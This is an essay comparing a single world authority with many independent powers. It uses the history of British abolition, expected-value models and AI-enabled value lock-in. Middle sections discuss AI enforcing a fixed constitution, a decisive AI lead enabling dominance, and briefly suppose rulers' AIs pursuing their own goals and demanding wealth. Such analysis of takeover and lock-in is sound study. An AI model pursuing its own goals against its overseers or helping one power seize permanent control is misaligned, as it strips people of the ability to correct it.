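These income figures cover only China and Europe, but many of the people who suffered from Europe's rivalries lived elsewhere. European states developed better ships and guns over centuries of fighting one another, and they also used them against the peoples of other continents. They competed for colonies too, and a power that left a colony alone could expect a rival to take it. In the 1790s the West Indian colonies, the United States and Brazil imported 771,000 enslaved Africans (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999, *Explaining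 Costly International Moral Action*).

### Ending the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best historical case of one power forcing a moral correction on others. Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, even though British ships had recently carried 52 percent of the people sold across the Atlantic and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Britain then worked until 1867 to make other countries stop. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mainly of disease, and it cost 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, Norway, the most generous foreign-aid donor of the late twentieth century, gave about 1 percent of its national income.

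Britain spent only 0.05 percent of its national income a year on ships, diplomacy and courts. Most of the remaining cost was trade it lost because it had given up the slave trade, and later slavery itself, while its competitors had not.

Rival slave economies benefited when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. Over the next 35 years, their sugar production more than tripled, while production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15 percent. Most other Atlantic powers agreed in principle to end the trade, but they saw British searches of their ships as an attack on their sovereignty. A slave trader could therefore escape the Royal Navy by raising a different flag, often the American one. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade. British shoppers also helped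 sustain the trade. When Parliament stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than British sugar in 1846, sugar production and the demand for slaves boomed in Brazil and Cuba.

At the campaign's peak, more than 14 percent of the British fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but were only modestly successful at reducing the trade. The major change came in 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade, and independent decisions by France and the United States with the rest.

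Britain's dominant navy enforced the ban on the slave trade without any world authority, but only against states too weak to resist. Its ships could burn slave ships in Rio's waters, but Britain backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and 1858, and it had to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845.

Rivalry also affected whether Britain corrected itself. Many Britons took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a punishment from God, and the movement against the slave trade grew quickly in the years afterward. War with revolutionary France then held the movement back, because the French republic had abolished slavery and abolition looked like a dangerous French idea. The House of Commons voted it down six times between 1795 and 1805. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, Britons could support abolition to show that they were better than the French.

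Foreign arguments mattered much less to British abolition than Hume or Mokyr might lead one to expect. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already considered slavery immoral, but before the early 1780s hardly anyone was trying to end it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes this gap between holding an ideal and feeling compelled to act on it. Kaufmann and Pape find that the people who did act were mostly Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and feared that God would punish the country for its sins. Help from foreign campaigners made little difference, and the connection with France hurt the cause.

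*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) gives more credit to diplomacy, which over several decades created one of the first international treaty regimes and a growing consensus that slavery was a crime against humanity. The two accounts are compatible if domestic politics explains why Britain began and diplomacy helps explain how that consensus spread.

The campaign also led to new mistakes. Many abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn Africans into pious Christians and obedient workers. Some of the naval stations on the West African coast later helped Europeans conquer the continent. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) concludes that the campaign largely succeeded, but only after corrections with far-reaching effects. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against making a myth of the campaign and urges liberals to use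 force sparingly.

### A world authority in 1780

If a single authority had ruled the world in 1780, it would almost certainly have permitted slavery. All the great powers permitted it, and even Britain had no significant movement against it. It is harder to say what the authority would have done over the next hundred years.

A world authority that turned against the slave trade could have ended it very quickly. Traders could not have switched to another country's flag, and planters in Cuba could not have profited from Britain's withdrawal from the trade. Ships actually carried about 2.1 million enslaved people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. If a world authority had let the trade continue from 1811 at its 1790s rate of 771,000 people a decade, the total would have reached 2.1 million in about 27 years, in 1838. By this crude measure, the authority would have had to abolish the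 trade before 1838 to do better than the divided world. The measure leaves out people who were already enslaved, and their children.

There are good reasons to doubt that a world republic would have acted by then. British abolitionists won because they were concentrated in one powerful country whose parties needed them. In 1807 only about 3.5 percent of England's adults were members of the three largest Dissenting churches, but after the reform of 1832 gave many Dissenters the vote, they made up an estimated 21 percent of the electorate and could often decide which party governed. England had about 1 percent of the world's population, so in a world republic the members of those three churches would have been roughly one adult in 3,000.

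They would also have faced slaveholders from Cuba, Brazil and the American South in the same parliament. The United States is a better guide to such a government than Britain. Abolishing slavery there took a constitutional amendment that three quarters of the states had to approve. There were enough slave states to block it, and it was ratified only after a civil war. An absolute ruler might have moved faster, as the Russian tsar did when he freed the serfs in 1861. But a ruler who can free people by decree can also enslave them again, as Napoleon did.

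Rebellion would also have been harder under a world authority. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and won partly because France was also fighting Britain and Spain. When Napoleon sent an army to retake the colony, a new war with Britain cut off reinforcements that a world authority could have kept sending.

A world authority would therefore probably have given up the slave trade later than Britain did, but then ended it everywhere much faster than Britain could. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would have been larger.

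### Whether lessons about inventions apply to values

Most of the evidence that division helped Europe is about technology and economic growth. A king who ignored a better cannon risked defeat by rivals who adopted it, but in the early nineteenth century states did not punish their rivals for keeping slaves. So even if division made Europe more inventive, it may not have made Europeans quicker to give up cruel but profitable practices.

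Only a few cases concern values. Locke's and Bayle's years in the Dutch Republic are evidence that people with unpopular moral arguments can find refuge in a divided world, and British abolition is evidence that a small minority can win over one powerful state. We can't learn much from either about how often this happens, because historians choose to study abolition partly because it succeeded. Many moral movements that most people have never heard of must have failed in every country.

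Britain also obstructed a correction, as the Soviet Union later did in Czechoslovakia. The Chinese government wanted to stop the opium trade, which was ruining many of its people, and in 1839 its officials destroyed opium that British merchants had been smuggling into the country. Britain then fought a war against China that lasted until 1842, while British ships were hunting slavers off Africa. It made China pay for the opium and open more ports to foreign merchants.

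Unified China had also made at least one moral reform that no foreign power forced on it. In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor abolished the legal status of several hereditary outcast groups, whose members could not sit the civil service examinations or marry ordinary people. He did this by decree, without having to persuade other powers or fear that a rival would gain from keeping such people down. But even an absolute ruler changed the law much faster than the habits behind it, and neighbours kept shunning many of these people for generations.

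The fall of past empires is weak evidence about how long a world authority would last. Distance and mountains hold large states back in the two models, but they are much less of an obstacle now. Rome and the Chinese dynasties also had armed outsiders ready to exploit their weakness, which a world authority would not have.

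## Whether either order can be left once it exists

A world authority might outlast every past empire. Independent powers that decide they would be better off under one government can still form it later, but people who decide that their world government was a mistake may be unable to dissolve it, since a singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy. A civilization that doesn't know which order is better should therefore keep its several independent powers.

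This argument from reversibility might persuade even someone who thinks a good singleton would correct its mistakes faster than rival powers correct theirs. But it works only if a singleton would be permanent, a divided world would stay free to unite, and waiting would not do too much harm.

### What the wait may cost

Suppose a world that unites now has a 70 percent chance of founding a singleton with good values, and the singleton keeps its values for ever, good or bad. If the world waits, people have time to improve their values and design a better constitution, which raises the chance to 90 percent. But the rival powers might ruin civilization in the meantime, for example in a nuclear war. Let *r* be the probability that they do. If a future with good values is worth 1 and any other future is worth 0, uniting now is worth 0.7 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *r*). Waiting is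 better as long as

*r* < 1 − 0.7/0.9 ≈ 22 percent

A world that faced a 10 percent risk of ruin should wait, and one that faced a 30 percent risk should unite at once.

These numbers are invented, but there are published estimates of the risk. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk per century stayed at that level, the cumulative risk would pass 22 percent after about 138 years, so waiting would be worth the risk for one century but not for two.

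Ord's figure includes dangers that a world government would face too. If a singleton had a 5 percent risk of ruin over the same period, the threshold for waiting would rise from 22 to 26 percent. Jebari and Adler expect global institutions to reduce nearly every major risk by ending wars and arms races between great powers and making it easier to cooperate against pandemics. The philosopher David Thorstad is less hopeful. The United States already has a reason to protect the 4 percent of humanity who live there, so he estimates that a world state would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit would come from ending the rivalry between great powers, however much the new government cared about preventing extinction. This is convincing for nuclear war, which takes two sides, but less so for an accident in the world government's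 own laboratory.

Competition may also erode values during the wait. In that case, the threshold is 1 − 0.7/*q*, where *q* is the chance that values are good when the wait ends.

| Chance of good values after waiting | Waiting is better if the risk of ruin is below |
|---|---|
| 90% (no erosion) | 22% |
| 85% | 18% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 7% |
| 70% or less | Never better |

If erosion cancels half of what people gained by waiting, the threshold falls by nearly half, and if it cancels the whole gain, waiting is not worth any risk.

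The threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that a bad singleton never improves. Suppose it has an even chance of eventually correcting its values, no matter when people establish it. Uniting now is then worth 0.85 and waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − *r*), so the threshold drops to about 10 percent. If every bad singleton eventually corrected itself, the only reason to wait would be to avoid the harm it did before then.

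A small but permanent loss can outweigh a small risk of extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists with advanced bioweapons. The world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would also make the world less diverse and more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5 percent at every later time. Uniting would therefore keep 95 percent of the future's value, while staying divided would keep 99 percent on average. The example assumes the 5 percent figure. If the risk of extinction were 10 percent, uniting would be the better choice.

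### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Founders have never had much control over what later generations do with their institutions, because successors can reinterpret the founding documents or ignore them. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution relying on advanced AI could instead pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

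In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill retells the argument with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. The power trains an AI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It makes every police and military robot obey the constitution, consult the AI in doubtful cases, and stop anyone from building robots loyal to something else. It stores copies of the AI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. It occasionally restarts an original copy, which checks whether the AIs now in charge still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

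Copies decay, but computers can compare them and repair the errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of an error at a given point, and once a year the institution restores every copy to what the majority have there. With three copies, the yearly chance that the majority is wrong at that point is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with nine about 1 in 82 million. This method protects only against independent errors, so it would preserve a flaw in the original.

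This kind of error correction can therefore prevent the institution from correcting its moral mistakes. If the constitution permitted keeping hens in cages, an AI that came to doubt the rule would count as damaged, and the institution would replace it with an earlier copy. An amendment procedure in the constitution could avoid this, but the founders would have to want one.

Human rulers might not need successors either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime might also design its citizens to agree with it, and would then hardly need to watch them. Free societies could also stop making moral progress. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works this way too, people who lived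 for ever, or who chose their children's values, could end it.

A ruler could start with much less than this. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After seventeen such periods, the government would have ruled for more than a million years. If it had a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 17 percent chance of lasting that long. If the risk halved each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, the chance would be 81 percent. So the government has to become more secure at each step, which better surveillance and longer lives might make possible.

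Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that even this would not last forever, because a power that dominated Earth would still have to compete with expanding alien civilizations. But that outside check would come only in roughly a billion years.

### Whether anyone could gain that much power

Goldstein and Salib point out that Finnveden and colleagues start from an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". No institution has ever had this, so Goldstein and Salib think the real question is how one could gain it. Regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist to prevent such dominance.

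Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might set up the institution by agreement. Groups with different values could each get some of what they wanted, and AIs could guarantee the bargain. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the groups would agree. In a democracy, losers accept defeat because they might win next time, and a permanent settlement would remove that chance. Groups that want to bind themselves can already use contracts and laws, which they can make as strong or lasting as they need. Rulers might also have trouble with their AIs, which could have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth.

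Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to avoid getting stuck because voters only have to see that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, without knowing the best policy in advance. They think this ability to remove leaders will matter even more in the future, when a bad ruler might live for centuries.

Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the technology alone will cause lock-in, but it is weaker as a prediction. No institution dominated in the past, but that is limited evidence about a world with machines that nobody had then. Elections and courts also restrain a government much more at home than abroad. American voters can replace a president who rules them badly, but nothing in their constitution obliges the United States to keep China strong enough to resist it. Voters also notice policies that hurt them, but they may think things are going well when a mistake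 mainly harms hens.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that locked-in values would matter much, because markets make people better off even when buyers and sellers are selfish. They concede that this holds only if being better off means getting what one wants. The benefit doesn't reach anyone who takes no part in the market, so the argument gives little reassurance about most of the mistakes compared here.

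### How many powers could get stuck

A government can use AI in this way without dominating the world, as long as it controls its own territory and keeps others out. MacAskill notes that individual countries could make their own constitutions permanent, and a world of ten such countries would be multipolar but not open to change.

Ten locked-in powers would no longer copy one another's discoveries, but they would still reduce the risk of the whole world ending up with bad values. If each independently has a 70 percent chance of good values, then on average 70 percent of the world ends up with good values, the same as under a singleton with a 70 percent chance. But the singleton has a 30 percent chance of getting everything wrong, while the chance that all ten powers do is about 1 in 170,000, so someone who wants at least part of the future to go well should prefer the ten powers. The chance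 that all ten get it right is only about 3 percent, so someone who could not accept any part of the future going badly should prefer the singleton.

Space settlement could cause this kind of lock-in even if nobody intended it, because distance may make star systems so easy to defend that whoever gets one first can keep it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

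The first division of the stars would then matter more than any later event. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would hold nearly everything from then on, and under an auction the richest would. MacAskill warns that a carefully designed procedure could also go wrong if its principles were mistaken. The decision could come soon after very advanced AI arrives, because sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

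Goldstein and Salib think later trade can undo an unequal start. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie controlled much of American oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that some groups would have nothing to trade. If two groups each want as much of the universe as possible and neither is in a hurry, any exchange of territory that benefits one will hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that the groups could still specialise and trade. One might develop better engines while the other built better computers, and both could then use more of the universe before its expansion carried the rest out of reach.

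They are probably right that trade would continue, but it could make both groups richer without changing either group's values. Standard Oil also lost its monopoly partly because an American court broke it up, and no court would have that power over a distant star system.

Goldstein and Salib also make an argument that concerns values more directly. People who want to avoid unwelcome moral truths have to isolate themselves, and isolation leaves them worse off. A visionary who retreats to the desert may die there along with his ideas, while an evangelist who talks to everyone risks being persuaded. If open discussion favours the truth, the truth should gradually spread. A strong defensive advantage undermines this argument by making isolation easy to sustain. A society with its own star could ignore everyone else for billions of years without running short of anything.

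Treaties could have a similar effect on Earth. MacAskill describes two countries that agree to make all their military and police AIs obey a treaty. Each country checks the other's AIs by examining how they work inside, which would require much better methods than exist now. This would solve the commitment problem that can lead rational states into war, because neither side could break its promise when it grew stronger. But neither side could correct the treaty alone, even if, for example, it had agreed that artificial minds have no legal rights and later discovered that these minds can suffer.

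*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major treaties, especially those on digital rights and space resources, lapse unless the parties renew them. It also suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space. Expiry dates would give people regular chances to reconsider, although a country could also extract concessions by threatening to let a good treaty lapse.

Powers that had settled separate stars might also be unable to unite. They could not conquer one another, and if their values were fixed they might never agree on a common government. Waiting therefore keeps the choice between one authority and many open only until the powers have settled separate stars.

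### Why the world may unite anyway

A divided world might also end without anyone choosing to end it. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is that people have lived in larger and larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. He also thinks a disaster could build support for a world authority, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography might make it harder.

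The trend is less steady than this list makes it seem. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. International institutions grew over the same period, but states can still leave them, as the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty and Britain left the European Union.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further than Bostrom in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). In Jebari and Adler's summary, Wendt argues that people and states want recognition as well as safety, and will sometimes risk their lives for recognition. Unequal recognition does not last, because those who lack it fight for it and those who have it get little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on. States therefore come to accept one another as equals, and their wars become more limited. A few rogue states can still attack, so the others band together,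 but this protection is not secure because any of them can withdraw. Only a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force can guarantee recognition to everyone, so Wendt thinks every other system will eventually break down. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form, with setbacks.

Even if every other system breaks down, the conclusion may not follow, because one unstable system might give way to another. A world state might also refuse recognition to some of its own people, giving them a reason to fight it.

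If a world state could never break up, one would be likely to arrive eventually, unless something such as space settlement prevented it first. Suppose a divided world has a 5 percent chance of uniting each century. If it can never divide again, the chance that it has united is 40 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 10,000. If a united world also has a 5 percent chance of breaking up each century, the world will be united only about half the time in the long run. Anyone who wants to wait because a permanent world state would be dangerous therefore has to explain what would keep the world divided.

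Other theories predict more unity without predicting a singleton. Jebari and Adler review several of them to support the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall permanently if humanity survives the next few centuries. In 1947 James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire. Daniel Deudney instead expects states to put their most dangerous weapons under shared control without creating a world state. Liberal theorists expect trade and common institutions to bind countries together until war is practically impossible. World trade rose from about 25 percent of global output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022.

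Jebari and Adler count all of these outcomes as a "world system of governance". This suits their purpose, because any of them might prevent a great war. But a union like the European Union is not a singleton, because its members can leave. Of these outcomes, only Burnham's empire and Wendt's world state are clearly singletons.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer rejects the whole prediction. He argues that powerful states use international institutions for their own ends, so other states will not submit to those institutions, and that oceans make it too hard for any state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler do not discuss the first objection in detail. They answer the second by pointing to nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberwarfare, which let a modern state use force much further away than the British Empire could. But better weapons help defenders too,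 and a nuclear-armed state can deter an enemy across an ocean.

### How large a lead in AI would be decisive

A divided world would unite most quickly if AI gave one power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest. How large that lead must be depends on how rivals can respond. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom notes that a power with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to keep others from catching up, especially in whatever it needed for its own security.

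Comparisons of AI models suggest that the leaders are a few months ahead. Many compare the best proprietary models, which their makers control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of about four months since January 2026.

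The lag is longer for skills that matter in a conflict. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best proprietary models did six to seven months earlier. All these figures cover only released models, so a lab that kept a much stronger model to itself would have a larger lead than they show.

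A lag of a few months matters more the faster AI improves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks 21 times as long. This is why MacAskill expects a small lead to become decisive if AI begins to speed up its own development. But Mozilla also finds that open models have been improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

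The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects the Chinese site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

China's own chip production is further behind. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic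 supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures don't measure the gap between the United States and China, because other Chinese companies also make chips and Nvidia sells to customers around the world.

So knowledge of how to build strong models has spread widely, but the computing power to run them has not. This could matter a great deal once AI does most research. If two powers had equally good models but one had fourteen times as many chips, that power could run about fourteen times as many AI researchers. Today's lead still does not look decisive, because China is only months behind in models and has nuclear weapons, and no one has shown that a better model could disarm China.

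A country or company could also turn a temporary lead into a permanent one without fighting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first seized the solar system's resources might get a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth. That country or company could then outgrow everyone else.

### What fast progress does to the case for waiting

In the waiting example, the world stayed divided until people chose to unite. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that one power takes over during the wait, and that such a power has only a 40 percent chance of having good values. The overall chance of good values after waiting then drops from 90 to 82.5 percent, and the highest risk of ruin at which waiting is still worthwhile drops from 22 to 15 percent. If the chance of a takeover is 40 percent or more, uniting now is at least as good as waiting, even if waiting carries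 no risk of ruin.

Fast progress would also leave less time for the thinking that is supposed to justify the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. People would still think, argue and hold elections at about their usual speed. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, with a Cuban Missile Crisis that lasts 31 hours. If the risk Ord assigns to a century came with a century's worth of technology, waiting would be worthwhile for about 14 years instead of 138. AI advisers could help people think faster, but improving the chance of good values would still depend on how quickly people came to trust and accept the advice.

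But founding a world government in a hurry would be dangerous for the same reason. Its founders would have little time to find the flaws in a constitution they might never be able to change. The attempt could also start the war it was meant to prevent, if some powers refused to join and the others tried to force them.

The powers could instead agree now on how to share what AI brings, through a treaty or a joint AI project, and leave the question of world government open. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before progress speeds up. Suppose, for example, that two powers each have an even chance of controlling the world, and each values a secure half of it at 80 percent of the whole. Both will accept an equal split, because the expected value of a contest is only 50 percent. If one later learns it has a 90 percent chance of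 winning, it will refuse an equal split. It might still accept a larger share, but the weaker power would have much less to bargain with.

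## Arrangements that combine common security with separate societies

A treaty to share power is one way to get some of the security of a single authority without giving up separate powers. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed others, and the same four questions apply to each. Can it stop destructive races? Can people, or whole societies, leave? Who corrects the highest authority when it makes a moral mistake? Can people undo the arrangement if it turns out badly?

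### A guard that only keeps the peace

The least intrusive singleton would be Bostrom's machine that guarantees security in the background. No arms race could start without its permission.

People mostly complain about rules they run into, so a ruler they hardly notice may be harder to correct, however attractive it sounds. If the machine quietly made certain experiments fail, or kept certain movements from finding a leader, perhaps nobody would realise there was a decision to object to. It would have to publish a record of what it had prevented, and people would need some way to check the record.

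In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defends a human version of this minimal authority, a state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and does very little else. The last chapter presents this state as a framework within which people could pursue many different utopias.

Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains the model behind it. In the model, people can create a world, complete with inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants can do the same, so they will leave for a better world if they can think of one. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live, and Nozick counts any such world as a utopia for the people in it. Since people want different things, there will be many utopias. In the real world, people can instead found communities and move between them.

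People lose a lot when they move between real communities, though, so stability is not a reliable test of utopia. Suppose a new community would be worth 5 more to you each year for thirty years, or 150 in all, but you would lose 200 by leaving your home, job and friends. You stay, and your old community looks stable even though you don't think it is the best one. A community can also look stable because it forces its members to remain. Bader concludes that stability is a sign of utopia only where people lose nothing by moving and nobody is coerced.

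Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in Nozick's chapter: that it is an inspiring ideal, that people with any utopian vision could endorse it, and that it is the best way to get close to utopia. Bader thinks none of them succeeds.

A community can also pass Nozick's test while making a moral mistake, because the test uses the inhabitants' own standards and holds their preferences fixed. For example, a community where everyone approves of keeping hens in cages would pass. The framework would let a few dissenters found a community without cages, and others might learn from their example, but the hens in the first community would remain in their cages.

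### The Archipelago

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on Slate Star Codex Abridged, describes a similar scheme in more detail. In it, a wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians and radical capitalists set up their own kinds of communities, and people who want to lose weight set up one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts lying around. All the communities contribute to the army of a united government, UniGov, which stops them from invading each other.

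Alexander describes UniGov's most important job as protecting people's ability to leave their community. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another community. If the old community tries to stop them or threatens their family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Young children may not know they can leave, so a UniGov representative teaches every child a compulsory class about the other communities and how to reach them. Anyone with nowhere particular to go can go to the capital.

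Alexander gives UniGov more duties as he thinks of more problems. It limits pollution that drifts from one community to another, enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and charges extra tax to parents who use a community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

It also forbids communities to broadcast films or ideas to others that don't want them. This would protect small cultures, but it would make it harder for societies to copy one another's corrections, which is one of the best features of having many societies and the only reason the ten in the earlier example did better than a singleton. A community that can shut out foreign ideas can also shut out information that would show it is making a mistake. The compulsory class would provide some of that information, but only to children.

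Alexander doubts that the freedom to leave would do as much as the scheme needs. Americans can already move to Canada, which is rich, nearby and mostly English-speaking, and many say they prefer its policies, but hardly any go. Moving between the fifty states is easier still, and few people do it for political reasons. He thinks property, family, friends and work keep people where they are, so a free ticket would remove only a small part of the difficulty of leaving. There is also no empty archipelago to settle. He suggests that online groups with their own rules could provide some of the same benefits, although their members would still live under the laws their neighbours voted for.

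### Who corrects the guard

UniGov is a singleton. It can defeat any community that challenges it, it taxes every community, and it decides who may settle new land. Bostrom's machine is also a singleton, even if people rarely notice it. If either makes a mistake, no foreign power can press it to stop, and nobody can emigrate beyond its reach.

A guard with few duties can make fewer mistakes, but they can still be terrible. It has to decide what counts as coercion and who is entitled to leave. If UniGov believes that only humans matter, it will refuse a ticket to an artificial mind that asks for one. Even protecting people from theft requires a view about what can be owned. A guard with the values of the United States Congress in 1850 would have treated a runaway slave as stolen property and sent the person back, and could have considered this part of its minimal duties.

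The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, makes a related objection. He argues that any actual state has "a life, and interests, of its own", which Nozick's account leaves out. The paper replies that Nozick describes an idealised state and needs to show only that it is consistent with the framework. That may be enough for a work of theory, but it doesn't help people decide whether to give a real organisation the only army.

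The communities could keep the guard weak enough to overrule. Suppose there are ten communities, each with an army of strength 1, and the guard has an army of strength 3. If strengths add up, the guard can defeat any one community, or two that conspire. But any four could overthrow it if the others stood aside. If those four were trying to conquer everyone else, the other six would have a reason to join the guard, giving them a combined strength of 9. This guard is not a singleton, and the communities can check its mistakes.

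The design has two weaknesses. Four communities might overthrow the guard because it had given tickets to people they wanted to keep, and the other six might not care enough to fight. The design also works only while the communities' combined strength is enough to defeat any one of them. If one community could secretly build a weapon that beat everyone else at once, the guard would need the power to search every laboratory and stop any work on such a weapon, and a guard with that power would be very hard to overrule.

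### Societies that can defend themselves

A strong defensive advantage, one of Assadi's three conditions, would remove the need for a guard against conquest, so there would be no top layer that could go wrong.

People inside these societies might be worse off than under UniGov. Borders that can stop an army can also prevent families from leaving, and neighbours could not come in to rescue them. Defences against invasion would not stop an engineered disease from spreading or remove the incentive to rush to claim empty territory. The arrangement would also end whenever somebody invented a better way to attack, even if nobody wanted it to.

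In his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a way to keep power spread out. Buterin argues that large organisations can use their size to grow faster than small ones, but that they have usually been held back because they were clumsy and their ideas spread to everybody else. He says automation now makes size less of a burden, and fewer ideas spread because companies can sell access to a product without letting customers study or change it.

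Leaks can stop a leader from pulling further ahead. Suppose a leader is one and a half times as strong as its rival and grows by 10 percent a year, while the rival grows by 8 percent. After fifty years the leader is about 3.8 times as strong. If the rival also gains 5 percent of the gap between them each year by learning from the leader, the leader's advantage instead shrinks to about 1.4 times and stays there.

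Buterin wants to increase this spread of capability. Governments could require common technical standards or tax closed technology. Developers could build products that work with a dominant company's system without the company's permission. Because this would also put powerful tools into more hands, Buterin combines it with an effort to develop technologies that favour defence.

Spreading capability makes a race for dominance less tempting, because a short-lived lead is worth less. It also leaves many people strong enough to resist a mistaken policy. But each additional owner of one of Bostrom's black balls increases the chance of disaster, and defences may not arrive in time. A technology is hard to recall once published, so this proposal would be hard to undo. Spreading capability could also make moral reforms harder to enforce. Britain could burn slave ships in Brazilian harbours only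 because Brazil was too weak to stop it.

### A federation whose common rules get weaker as they spread

Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilization spread over many planets, with markets, elections and "a vast hierarchy of federated levels". Levels that cover more territory would impose weaker requirements. A planet might govern itself with very little interference, while the planets in a large region of space might agree only on the basic rules needed for peaceful relations.

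They expect this to work through institutions that give ordinary leaders a reason to behave well, without everyone having to be wise. One of their arguments comes from selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader has a budget of 100 and can either divide it among supporters or spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 5 to every inhabitant. A dictator who needs only 5 supporters can give each of them 20, which they will prefer to the water. An elected leader who needs 51 supporters can give each of them only about 2, so they will prefer the water. In this example, supporters are better off with the public good whenever a leader needs more than 20 of them.

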